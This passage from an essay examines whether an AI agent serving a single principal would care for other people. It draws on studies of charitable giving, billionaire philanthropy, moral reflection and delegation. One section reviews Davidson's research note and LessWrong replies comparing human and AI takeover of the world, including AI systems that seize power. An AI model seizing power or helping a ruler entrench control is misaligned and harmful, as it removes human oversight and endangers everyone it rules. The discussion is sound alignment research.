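This is evidence against the idea that selfish wants run out as people get richer, although Europeans also pay high taxes that support poor people, and Nigerians probably know more people who need help. Wealth doesn't necessarily make people meaner. In the Netherlands, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop put transparent envelopes of money through the wrong letterboxes, and found that rich households returned more of them than poor households. They attributed the difference to the poor households' greater need for the money.

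If Harriet is chosen at random, her nationality is a poor guide to how much she cares about other people. In the Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, researchers asked 80,000 people in 76 countries how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would give to a good cause, and how willing they were to give without expecting anything in return. Differences between countries accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in altruism. Some of the other 88 percent is measurement error, since two questions can't measure anyone's altruism precisely, but a lot of it must reflect real differences between people in the same country. Choosing a principal at random would therefore be risky even if every candidate came from the most generous country.

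### From a donation to a caring factor

Harriet's $45 could badly misrepresent how much she cares, because other people can also help. Suppose that a thousand people have $50,000 each and all care about the same poor village, with a factor of 0.1. Everything is logarithmic, and the village has only what they give it. If Harriet were the only possible donor, she would give $4,545, which is a tenth of what she kept. With *n* donors who each have income *y* and factor *a*, and who each take the others' gifts as settled, each gives

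*g* = *ay* / (*n* + *a*)

With a thousand donors, each gives $5, so the village gets $5,000 in total, hardly more than Harriet alone would have given. Economists call this free riding, and it doesn't require anyone to be callous. An agent that saw Harriet give $5 and ignored the other donors would estimate her factor at 0.0001, a thousand times too low.

If all thousand could bind themselves to give equal amounts, they would choose $4,545 each and the village would get $4.5 million. Robbie might be able to arrange such an agreement. But if he only managed Harriet's $50,000, he would give $5, because she prefers other people to pay. He would give much more if he controlled so much of the world's wealth that there were no other donors to rely on.

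Taxes can displace gifts as well. If the government took $3 from each of the thousand and spent it on the village, each person would cut their gift to $2. Andreoni and Abigail Payne found in 2011 that when an American charity received an extra dollar in government grants, private donations to it fell by about 75 cents. But this was mostly because the charity did less fundraising, which suggests that many donors give because somebody asks them to.

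Some people who give would rather not be asked. In a 2012 study, Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier left flyers telling households when a fundraiser would call. The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When the flyer included a box households could tick to decline the visit, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent. If Harriet gives at the door only because refusing is awkward, Robbie can answer the door and refuse for her, so the charity gets nothing.

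Donors can also get something back. In the United States, taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of every dollar that an ultra-wealthy person donates, according to *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report by critics of big philanthropy at the Institute for Policy Studies. At that rate, giving a dollar costs the donor 27 cents, so the gift shows only that she values the charity having a dollar at least as much as having 27 cents herself. Even that overstates how much she values the charity's dollar if she also wanted her name on a building, in which case Robbie might find a cheaper way to get her admired.

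On the other hand, Harriet may give little because she doubts that giving works. Elon Musk, for example, has said that it is hard to give money away and do real good. Most donors also have little idea how much charities differ in effectiveness. Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in 2020 that ordinary Americans typically thought the best charities for the global poor were 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts typically said 100 times. Robbie could find the best ones. If Harriet's concern for the recipients is linear, finding them could move her from giving nothing to giving a great deal. If it is logarithmic and the recipients have no other income, Robbie would give the same amount on her behalf as before, but it would achieve far more.

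An agent might give more than its principal does, because it can coordinate donors and knows what works. It might also give less, because nobody can embarrass it. The outcome depends on the principal's reasons for giving, which we can't tell from the size of her donations.

### The people likely to own such an agent

The owners of the most capable agents will probably be very rich. Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes* reproduces a 2025 Forbes survey of the 400 richest Americans. Forbes calculated each person's lifetime giving as a share of that giving plus their current fortune. The 400 together had given 4.6 percent. Forty percent of them had given less than 1 percent, and only eleven had given 20 percent or more. By September 2026 the figure for the whole group was 4 percent, according to a Forbes article linked in Mark's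 (2026) *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire*.

Randall (2026), in *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*, reports that the dollar value of gifts from ultra-wealthy Americans rose 43 percent between 2022 and 2025. The share of their wealth that they give has fallen because their fortunes have grown faster.

The 4.6 percent is a share of wealth, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7 percent of income that ordinary Americans give. Suppose Harriet earns $50,000 a year for forty years, gives away 1.7 percent of it, and ends up with savings of $200,000. She has given $34,000. Forbes's method would divide that by the total of her gifts and savings, $234,000, to get 14.5 percent, which is well above the figure for most of the 400. However, this overstates her generosity, because the method ignores the money she spent on rent and food.

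People who already control large parts of the AI industry have mostly given away very little of their wealth. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reproduces Forbes's estimates of the share each has given away: 0.06 percent for Musk, 0.03 and 2.01 percent for Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 2.78 percent for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and 0.11 percent for Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In its survey of the 400 richest Americans, Forbes did not count money still held by foundations, and it can easily miss private gifts. Founders may also keep shares to retain control of a company they think is doing good. Even so, an agent that learned Huang's caring factors from his donations would start from a very low estimate.

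Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). The best evidence on such promises comes from the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signatories promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or at death.

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, found that of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half their wealth. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had met the pledge, and one, Chuck Feeney, had given away his entire $8 billion while he was alive. Thirty-two of the original signatories were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had grown by 283 percent since they signed, or 166 percent after inflation. They would have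 had to give another $367 billion to meet their pledges immediately, which implies that they had given away about 16 percent.

The report's fulfilment figures count gifts to foundations, which make up most of what the Arnolds gave, although a Giving Pledge spokesperson called the report misleading for leaving such gifts out (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). Leaving them out would make the record look much worse, since about 80 percent of the original signatories' donations went to private foundations, which can take years to spend the money. A fairer defence is that living signatories still have time to fulfil the pledge. Signatories are also self-selected, so 16 percent is probably higher than one should expect from a typical billionaire.

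Large gifts can also reveal very little about how much someone would sacrifice. Fowler (2026), in *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*, recalls that Buffett, who has given away more money than anyone else, told a reporter in 2010 that he had never given up a meal, a movie or a vacation trip. Any positive caring factor would justify a gift that requires no sacrifice. By the same reasoning, a billionaire who has more than he can spend and still doesn't give must want the money for something else, such as control, rank, his children or a larger gift later. An agent would need to know which, and it couldn't always tell from bank statements, since they can be identical for a founder who is waiting to give and one who wants to stay ahead of his rivals.

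When the stakes are small, rich people can look extremely generous. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy had Dutch millionaires play the dictator game, in which they chose how to split 100 euros with a stranger on a low income. They gave away 71 euros on average, far more than ordinary players do. An agent that treated the 100 euros as everything the millionaires owned would expect them to give away most of their wealth, which few rich people have done.

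### Who would seize one

Someone who takes control of an agent by force or fraud may differ from both ordinary people and founders. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers this possibility in a research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He compares an AI system that takes over the world for its own ends with a person who uses AI to do it, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse.

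Davidson argues that current AI systems are kinder and more patient than most people because developers reward them for it, whereas evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it. But an AI or a person who seized power would not be typical. The AI's training would have failed in an important way, and the person would be more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. People can also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI.

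Davidson grants that this selection could make AI takeover worse than human takeover, because AI values might vary more than human ones. Suppose people's values score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems' values average 1, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that any human or AI scoring below −1 seizes power if they can. The people who seize power then average about −1.5 and the AI systems that seize power average about −2.1, even though AI systems in general have better values. Davidson doubts that a cut-off like this is quite right. Whether somebody seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on what they want the power for, so a person with generous aims but no such restraint might also seize it.

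Selection can matter a great deal even if ruthless people are rare. If 1 percent of people are ruthless and they are fifty times as likely as others to seize such an agent, about a third of those who seize one will be ruthless.

Nobody has measured the real multiplier, but ordinary leadership seems to select for dark traits only weakly. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found a correlation of 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. If the traits follow a bell curve, 2.3 percent of people score more than two standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.07, that share would be about 3.5 percent among people in a position that one person in a hundred reaches, and about 5 percent in a position that one in a million reaches. This is reassuring about the likely owner if the founder of an AI company rises in much the same way as other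 managers do.

This evidence is less reassuring about somebody who takes power without permission, since employers and voters can reject a candidate who frightens them. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros collected experts' ratings of more than 150 political leaders, and the autocrats scored lower on agreeableness and higher on all three dark traits. The sample contained few autocrats, and experts who disapprove of a leader's conduct may rate his personality more harshly. Still, the difference is in the direction Davidson expects.

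### Rulers with few checks

Power may also change people who were decent when they got it. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers earned and could take more for themselves at a cost to the group. In the first study, of 478 people, leaders took more when they had more followers and when they had more options. In the second, of 240, the more honest leaders behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too. If this holds for larger prizes, and Robbie learned Harriet's preferences before she became powerful, it might treat her neighbours better than she later would.

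The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses Leopold II as a natural experiment, because he ruled two countries at once under very different constraints. As king of Belgium, Leopold shared power with a parliament, and the country extended the vote and restricted child labour during his reign. The Congo Free State was his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. His agents forced people to collect rubber, took hostages and killed those who resisted, and some historians estimate that the population fell by as much as ten million. Leopold needed the goodwill of the Belgians but only the labour of the Congolese. He may well have cared less about the Congolese too, because of racism and distance. Either way, his record in Belgium would have been a very poor guide to what an agent working only for him would do elsewhere.

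More systematic evidence suggests that a ruler's identity matters most to the people he rules when little restrains him. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied economic growth after national leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the timing of each change was a matter of chance. Growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but they found no such effect for democratic leaders. Differences in the autocrats' competence could explain this as easily as differences in their concern for others.

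Autocrats do look after some people. Roland Hodler and Paul Raschky used satellite images of 126 countries to compare how brightly regions were lit at night. A region became about 4 percent brighter when someone born there led the country, and the effect was stronger where political institutions were weak. This looks like the familiar pattern of people caring more about those close to them, in this case with public money to spend, although leaders may also be rewarding supporters they need.

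### Whether people would still be better off under a human

Many replies to Davidson defend human control. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter read his arguments and still concluded, with significant uncertainty, that a human takeover would be better in expectation. Another pointed out that almost no competent person wants humanity to go extinct, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction without aiming at it. On this view, human values vary less than AI values might, so the worst outcomes of a human takeover would be less bad.

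Someone objected that no human has ever been powerful enough to test this. Conquerors have had practical reasons to get along with at least some people. Hitler needed his inner circle, but with machines that could replace everyone, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. The defender of human control replied that, beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things from other people, and that imitations wouldn't satisfy them. But the defender accepted that a dictator might want everyone's fear as easily as their love. A wish for fear would keep Harriet's neighbours alive without making their lives worth much. The objector also expected AI companions to be funnier and friendlier than people, in which case a dictator might not need the neighbours at all.

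A more unusual argument is that even a terrible ruler rarely has strong preferences about distant galaxies. One commenter therefore expected most of the universe to turn out pretty well, with bad conditions only near the dictator. Someone replied that a power-seeker who did not care about distant people would have no reason to leave them any resources, and would send machines to collect the matter for himself. The first commenter assumes that a ruler who does not care about distant people would also have no use for their resources.

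Several commenters also thought that humanity could recover from a human takeover more easily, because rulers die, can be persuaded to change their minds, and may have kinder children. Davidson answered that somebody who had seized power would ask a superintelligent adviser how to cement it, and the adviser could probably make them immortal. A change of heart may not help either if the ruler's agent still serves the preferences they had when they took over.

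## Whether reflection would make a person care more about others

An agent that serves Harriet's extrapolated volition would act now on what she would want after reflection, so her neighbours could benefit from a change of heart she hasn't had yet. Her record of giving might then matter little. She walks past collecting tins today, but perhaps she would stop if she really understood what the money does. Many people who expect an agent with a single principal to be good for everyone else are counting on such a change, so it matters whether reflection tends to make people kinder.

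### Knowing more, and knowing oneself

Yudkowsky's extrapolation gives a person more knowledge, more arguments and more self-understanding. An article on LessWrong illustrates how this could change someone's mind. In its example, a person wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations would dissuade them. The same person wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is kindness. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would reconsider.

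Reflection makes a person less hostile here only because of something they already cared about, as with Fred's plan to murder Steve. A Montague who cared only about his family's honour could learn nothing from the talk except how to take revenge more safely.

Self-knowledge can also remove concern for others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew that they came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. If Harriet's feelings about malaria are like Betty's, a printout of her emotions would lead her to stop caring about people with malaria.

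The philosopher Peter Singer makes a more general argument. According to Marshall and colleagues (2025), he thinks that people's concern has widened from family and tribe to nation and race and is beginning to include all of humanity, and that our capacity for reason drives this change. They also mention a reaction from people who think we should cultivate narrower concern, and someone who considered every argument would have to consider those people's arguments too.

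*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts two ways a person might come to care more about others. One is to follow the Golden Rule by imagining yourself in the other person's place. The other, urged by the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, is to extend the concern you already have for those nearby. For example, if Harriet would do anything for her sister, and can find no important difference between her sister and a stranger, she has a reason to do more for the stranger.

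But there is usually more than one way to become consistent. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. These beliefs conflict, so he has to give one up. Giving up the second would make him more generous, but he gives up the third and can go on buying suits.

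### Smith's ideal agents

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that if every possible rational being reflected until they were fully rational, they would all want the same things for their own sake, however different their original desires. He thought this would include wanting people to flourish or to receive equal concern and respect.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that his defence of this claim failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully examine each other's premises and each find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Smith would need to know which desires were right to say which of them had reasoned ideally, but he had hoped to learn which desires were right from what ideal reasoners agreed on.

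Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on those beliefs, and some do this better than others. Smith thinks the best possible agents would still succeed if their circumstances were somewhat different. An agent can fail because its desires at one time frustrate its desires at another, or because other agents get in its way. Both kinds of failure are less likely if every agent wants everyone to be able to learn about the world and get what they want, and wants not to interfere with anyone doing so. Smith concludes that any ideal agent has these two desires, whatever else it wants.

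Harriet is a difficult case for this argument. Smith considers an agent that succeeds because it can dominate everybody else, and objects that its success is fragile, since it would fail in similar situations where it was weaker. But Robbie makes Harriet's dominance much less fragile, because if he is capable enough, there may be hardly any similar situations in which her neighbours could stop her. Smith also stipulates that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, which rules out domination. However, if a designer told Robbie to follow an ideal Harriet in this sense, her concern for others would come from the designer's choice of definition. It might be a good choice, but the real Harriet could reasonably ask whether the ideal Harriet was still her.

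Even if Smith is right, we can't tell how much weight the neighbours' wishes would get. He says the two desires must be "suitably strong" but leaves the ideal agent to balance them against its other desires.

### Where a person starts

On the opposing view, which goes back to Hume, reason can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want for its own sake. Bernard Williams developed a version in which a person's reasons depend on what they would want if they started from their existing motives, corrected their false beliefs, learned the relevant facts, imagined their options vividly and reasoned well. Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith's original account of rational deliberation was close to Williams's. Smith's account added a concern for coherence and freedom from conditions such as depression, but nothing that would obviously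 lead people with very different motives to want the same things.

Smith also cited historical evidence that moral disputes that once looked hopeless have ended in agreement, partly because people argued about them. Sobel replies that much of this agreement arose among people who already shared a moral vocabulary and education. Some of it rested on factual mistakes or religious authority, and some came about because the people who might have objected were in a poor position to do so. Smith would need historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

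Sobel also distinguishes thin convergence, such as two people both wanting to hear music, from thick convergence, such as both wanting to hear the same album very loud. Perhaps everyone would agree, on reflection, that other people's wellbeing matters. That agreement would be thin, because one person could have a caring factor of 0.5 for strangers and another a factor of a billionth.

Harriet's neighbours, though, only need her to end up caring about them, whether or not everybody converges. *The Moral Problem* responds to the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his own organisation. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to Harman is inadequate. If the criminal can be fully rational, reflection alone won't protect outsiders from him, or from a Harriet who cares only about her friends.

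Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), calls the claim that people's values would robustly converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through several stations and then split. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all approve of giving to charity, but they would do very different things with unlimited power. Even classical and negative utilitarians, who often think alike and read the same blogs, would disagree at the extreme, where one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would prefer it empty. Carlsmith still expects that a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that turned it into paperclips. Harriet's neighbours would presumably be satisfied if she kept the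 reservoir full, even if she was wrong about what to do with distant galaxies.

Reflection may also lead the same person to different values, depending on what it includes. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose Harriet thinks of herself as an altruist and learns that the novel would convert her too. In Robbie's model of her reflection, she ends up selfish and grateful for the change if he includes the novel, but kind if he excludes it as brainwashing. He could let the present Harriet decide what to exclude, and she would probably exclude the novel, but a Harriet who started out selfish could likewise exclude Peter Singer's arguments for helping others.

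Supporters of extrapolation accept some of this. The LessWrong article defines what is right separately for each person at each moment, as whatever that person's extrapolation would produce. According to Arbital, it is unlikely that all humans embody the same implicit moral questions, so people might still disagree even with perfect information.

### Status games and private utopias

In 2021, Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy, who both write about AI alignment, had a long online exchange about most people's values. Dai complained that many alignment researchers assume other people, like them, suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way out. He thought most people's morality grows out of competition for status. He quoted Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which argues that people display virtue to win esteem and cites a study in which only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations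 were anonymous.

This competition makes people help one another, but the group decides what counts as virtue. Storr's examples include Marie Stopes, a heroine of the birth control movement who was also an antisemite and a eugenicist. Dai worried that such people might ask an AI to make them more moral when they partly wanted fewer doubts about their existing beliefs. The AI's help would then entrench their views.

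Kosoy replied that nearly everybody plays status games, including moral philosophers, who belong to a tribe that awards status differently. But she thought these games determine only which values people pretend to have. She took a person's real values to be those that make the person look most like a rational agent, and said they are "to a large extent genetic and immutable". Most people's real values include other people's happiness, she said, though the weight is "very unequally distributed". Dai pointed out that these weights hadn't prevented people from committing atrocities in the name of morality, and Kosoy agreed.

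If Kosoy is right, reflection would make Harriet neither better nor worse, and how her neighbours fare would depend on how much weight she already gives them. If Dai is right, her concern for others could depend on whose approval she wants, and Robbie might find people for her who are easier to please. The dictator games give Kosoy some support, since people still gave something even when the experimenter couldn't see who had given it. However, Storr thinks that people who do good in private enjoy the approval of an imaginary audience, which an experimenter can't remove.

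Kosoy was fairly optimistic anyway. She thought an AI that combined everyone's values sensibly would, at worst, build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person liked. Dai asked who else would live in these utopias, since people who care about status need somebody to outrank. They might create low-status people to dominate, or copies of their enemies to punish. Kosoy would forbid copying existing people without their consent, but would allow the creation of low-status people. She conceded that this could be bad, but still preferred it to an AI turning the world into paperclips.

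In Kosoy's scheme, only people alive when the AI starts would have a say. Anyone created later would depend on how much the existing people cared about them. The inhabitants of a private utopia would therefore be in much the same position as Harriet's neighbours, since an AI would run their world according to one person's wishes.

Existing people would have better protection, because Kosoy proposed two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI replaces each person's utility function *u* with

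D*u*(*x*, *x*′, *y*) = max over *z* of *u*(*x*, *z*, *y*)

Here *x* is that person's own experiences, *x*′ is everyone else's, and *y* is whatever nobody can observe. The new function scores each outcome as if everyone else were having the experiences this person would most like them to have. Someone who wants his neighbour to suffer gains nothing by bargaining for it, because the AI treats that wish as already satisfied. The second round uses the original functions but starts from the result of the first, so people can still trade and act on their concern for others.

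This wouldn't work for a Robbie who served Harriet alone. The first step ignores kind wishes about other people as well as cruel ones, which is harmless when those people are bargaining for themselves. Harriet's neighbours take no part in the bargaining, so if Robbie ignored her concern for them, it would give no weight to what they want.

Dai and Kosoy also disagreed about how good a universe of private utopias would be. Dai's rough guess was that a utilitarian would place it about midway between paperclips and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If paperclips score 1 and the best future scores 10⁴⁰, the midpoint on that scale is 10²⁰. This is far more than 1, but only one part in a hundred billion billion of 10⁴⁰. On the linear scale that a utilitarian would use, the private utopias therefore fall almost as far short of the best future as the paperclips do.

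Kosoy answered that hardly anybody is a utilitarian, and that a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loved to use their atoms for happier minds. Dai wasn't a utilitarian either, but he thought he might become something like one after enough reflection, and he wanted a future that he wouldn't then regard as a huge disappointment. Kosoy was "moderately sure" of her own values. She was surer that they were close enough to most people's for her to seek a compromise, and if most people turned out to be utilitarians, the compromise would suit utilitarians. That wouldn't help Dai if he became a utilitarian and most people didn't.

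Private utopias look better to Kosoy partly because she thinks people care little about what happens far away from them. She had sketched a model of this. Alice's affinity for Bob is the total of their past interactions, with older ones counting for less. The greater the affinity, the shorter the social distance, and people who have never met are as far apart as the shortest chain of acquaintances between them. If *d* is a person's distance from Alice and *w* is their wellbeing, she values the world at

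Σ λ^*d* × *w*

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 10 people at distance 1, 100 at distance 2 and so on, and λ is 0.05. The 10 closest people have a total weight of 0.5, the next 100 have 0.25, the next 1,000 have 0.125, and everyone together has a weight of about 1, the same as Alice. Each of the million people at distance 6 gets one 64-millionth. Kosoy requires λ to be small enough for the total to stay finite, even in an infinite universe.

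Kosoy calls this a toy model, and an agent that took it literally would do some odd things. For example, Robbie could raise Alice's score by introducing her to happy people. The model also can't represent hatred, because every interaction, even a cruel one, brings people closer. It gives arguments no role, which fits Kosoy's view that values are largely fixed.

### What arguments do to donations

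Psychologists have tested how a few minutes with a moral argument affects donations, though they can't run the reflection that Yudkowsky imagines. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to an effective charity for children in poor countries. Some first read a version of Singer's argument that if you would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, you should also help distant children. They also read that our preference for nearby victims is a product of evolution. Others saw an appeal with a photograph of one child in need.

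| What people saw first | Average pledge out of $100 |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| The photograph | $45.51 |
| The photograph, then the argument | $43.94 |
| The argument, then the photograph | $47.40 |

The argument raised pledges by about $6, or a fifth of a standard deviation. With just under 200 people in each group, the 95 percent range for the difference is roughly zero to $13. People who had read the argument reported no more sympathy for poor children than people who had read nothing, and no significantly greater sense of closeness or moral responsibility. The argument may therefore have raised pledges without making people care more about the children.

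If people treated the $100 as all the money there was, and valued money logarithmically, these pledges would imply that the argument raised their caring factor from 0.55 to 0.72, or about 30 percent. Raising all of Harriet's factors by 30 percent might make little difference. Strangers would still get nothing if her terms were linear and her factors stayed below 1. If her terms were logarithmic and her factor for each of eight billion strangers started at a billionth, their combined share would rise from 89 to 91 percent.

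Other researchers found arguments less effective. Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018), in *Narrative but Not Philosophical Argument Motivates Giving to Charity*, found that a story increased giving and an argument did not. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, report four experiments that compared arguments with a story about a child whose life improved because of donations. In three of them, people had a 10 percent chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity. Schwitzgebel writes in Nautilus that moving stories raised donations compared with a passage from a school physics textbook, but that his team's arguments never did.

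He wondered whether the arguments were just badly written, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for a better one. Singer and Matthew Lindauer won in 2020 with an argument about preventable blindness in poor countries. People who read it gave about $4 of a possible $10, compared with about $2.60 in the control group. So an argument can get people to give more, although this one was found through a contest.

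Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, found that a Singer-style argument, facts about a cash transfer programme and exercises in taking another person's perspective all raised donations, while a recipient's own story raised them most. When they told some people that the programme was highly effective and others that it had barely helped, both groups gave about the same amount. The readers seem to have responded to the presence of numbers and not to what the numbers meant, which casts doubt on the idea that better information improves people's giving. An extrapolated Harriet would presumably notice whether the programme worked, but these experiments can't show how that would affect her giving.

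In at least one experiment, learning about a bias in how people give made participants less generous. People tend to give more to one named victim than to many anonymous ones. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic told some participants about this bias before asking for a donation. Each participant had five one-dollar bills and could give as many as they liked, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Learning about the bias cut the average gift to a named girl from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts to anonymous victims stayed at around $1.20. Like Giovanni, the participants who learned about the bias became more consistent but not more generous.

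Making Harriet think for longer would probably not change how kind she is. Some psychologists have concluded that people are kind by instinct and that thinking gets in the way. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments. People assigned to decide quickly contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those assigned to decide slowly, whereas in the original data they contributed 8.6 points more. Among those who kept to the time limits, the fast group still contributed about 10 points more, but this comparison leaves out two-thirds of that group, and people who decide quickly may be more cooperative to begin with. In 2020, Hanna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens published a meta-analysis of 22 studies of altruism with more than 12,000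 people, and found an overall effect very close to zero.

All these experiments differ greatly from extrapolation. People spent a few minutes on one decision, usually about money they might never receive, and the arguments they read were all in favour of giving. Someone who reflected for years would also hear replies to Singer and could raise objections. The experiments also don't show whether the effects last. Chicago Policy Review's *Want to Spark Charity?* (2020) suggests that rational appeals could be especially promising for long-term change, but notes that Lindauer and colleagues call for more research on this.

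Studies of what students eat provide better evidence about how long the effects last. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,143 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, with some reading and a 50-minute discussion. In the group that studied meat, the share of campus meal purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while the other group's share didn't change. In a separate study, Andrew Jalil and colleagues found that students who had heard a 50-minute talk on meat, climate change and health bought less meat for three years. Some of them may have been thinking of their own health, and eating less meat is a smaller sacrifice than giving away a large sum of money, but an hour of instruction can evidently have lasting effects.

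Conversations with AI can also change people's minds. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it briefly with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was no weaker two months later. But these people were wrong about facts, and the model could show them evidence. If Harriet knows all the facts about her neighbours and still doesn't care about them, it is less clear how an AI could change that.

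Ethics professors have reflected on morality for far longer than anyone in these experiments. In a series of studies published from 2009 to 2015, Schwitzgebel consistently found that they behave no better than other professors. But in a survey he ran with Joshua Rust, 60 percent of ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Even so, 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten meat at their last evening meal, a share not significantly different from that of the other professors. People who already worried about animals may have been more likely to take up ethics, so the survey doesn't prove that reflection changed anyone's mind. An agent that inferred what these professors want from what they eat would go on serving them meat, while one that followed their considered opinions might stop.

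## What happens when people delegate to agents and machines

The evidence about Harriet so far comes mostly from things people did themselves, such as splitting the money, answering the door or buying the meal. Robbie would do these things for her, and people often act differently when someone else carries out their wishes. An agent that learned Harriet's preferences by watching what she does herself might therefore misjudge what she would want it to do for her.

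### Hiring someone to decide

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly had money to share with a recipient. Some decided how much to share themselves, while others hired an agent to decide for them. When agents decided, recipients got significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing.

Principals could get agents to share little without asking them to. They only had to keep hiring agents who shared little, which gave agents who wanted to be hired a reason to do so. Hamman and colleagues suggest that people may delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for being selfish. Other people seem to let them avoid it. In a 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, players could choose an unfair split themselves or leave the choice to somebody else. When the split was unfair, the people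 who lost out mainly punished whoever had made the choice.

Like the dictators who avoided finding out what the stranger would get, Harriet may care about the recipient or may only want to avoid feeling mean. She would hire the same agents either way, so Robbie can't tell from her choice of agents whether she would want him to keep giving.

### Setting a machine's goal

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested delegation to machines. People rolled a die in private ten times and got one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, and they instructed the machine in one of three ways:

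| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | About 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data that the person picked | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people took part and could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

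The dial is the closest of these to building an agent for Harriet, because she picks a goal and leaves the method to the machine. She can cheat with the dial just by choosing profit as the goal, whereas to cheat by writing rules she has to write that a 2 should become a 6. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way.

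So Robbie would form very different ideas of Harriet's honesty if he watched her report her own rolls than if he watched her set the dial. Both could be accurate if, like Alice in the earlier example, she cares only about lies she tells herself. But she may have set the dial without thinking about what the machine would do, and be ashamed when she finds out. The dial also had no setting for "whatever I would want, all things considered", which is what Robbie is supposed to maximise.

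The die game has no obvious victim apart from the experimenters, so Köbis and colleagues also used a game about tax. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35 percent of what they declared, and they could keep all the income they didn't declare. On average, people intended human agents to declare 85.0 percent of the income and machines to declare 82.9 percent. The difference is small, although Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would matter a great deal to a tax authority.

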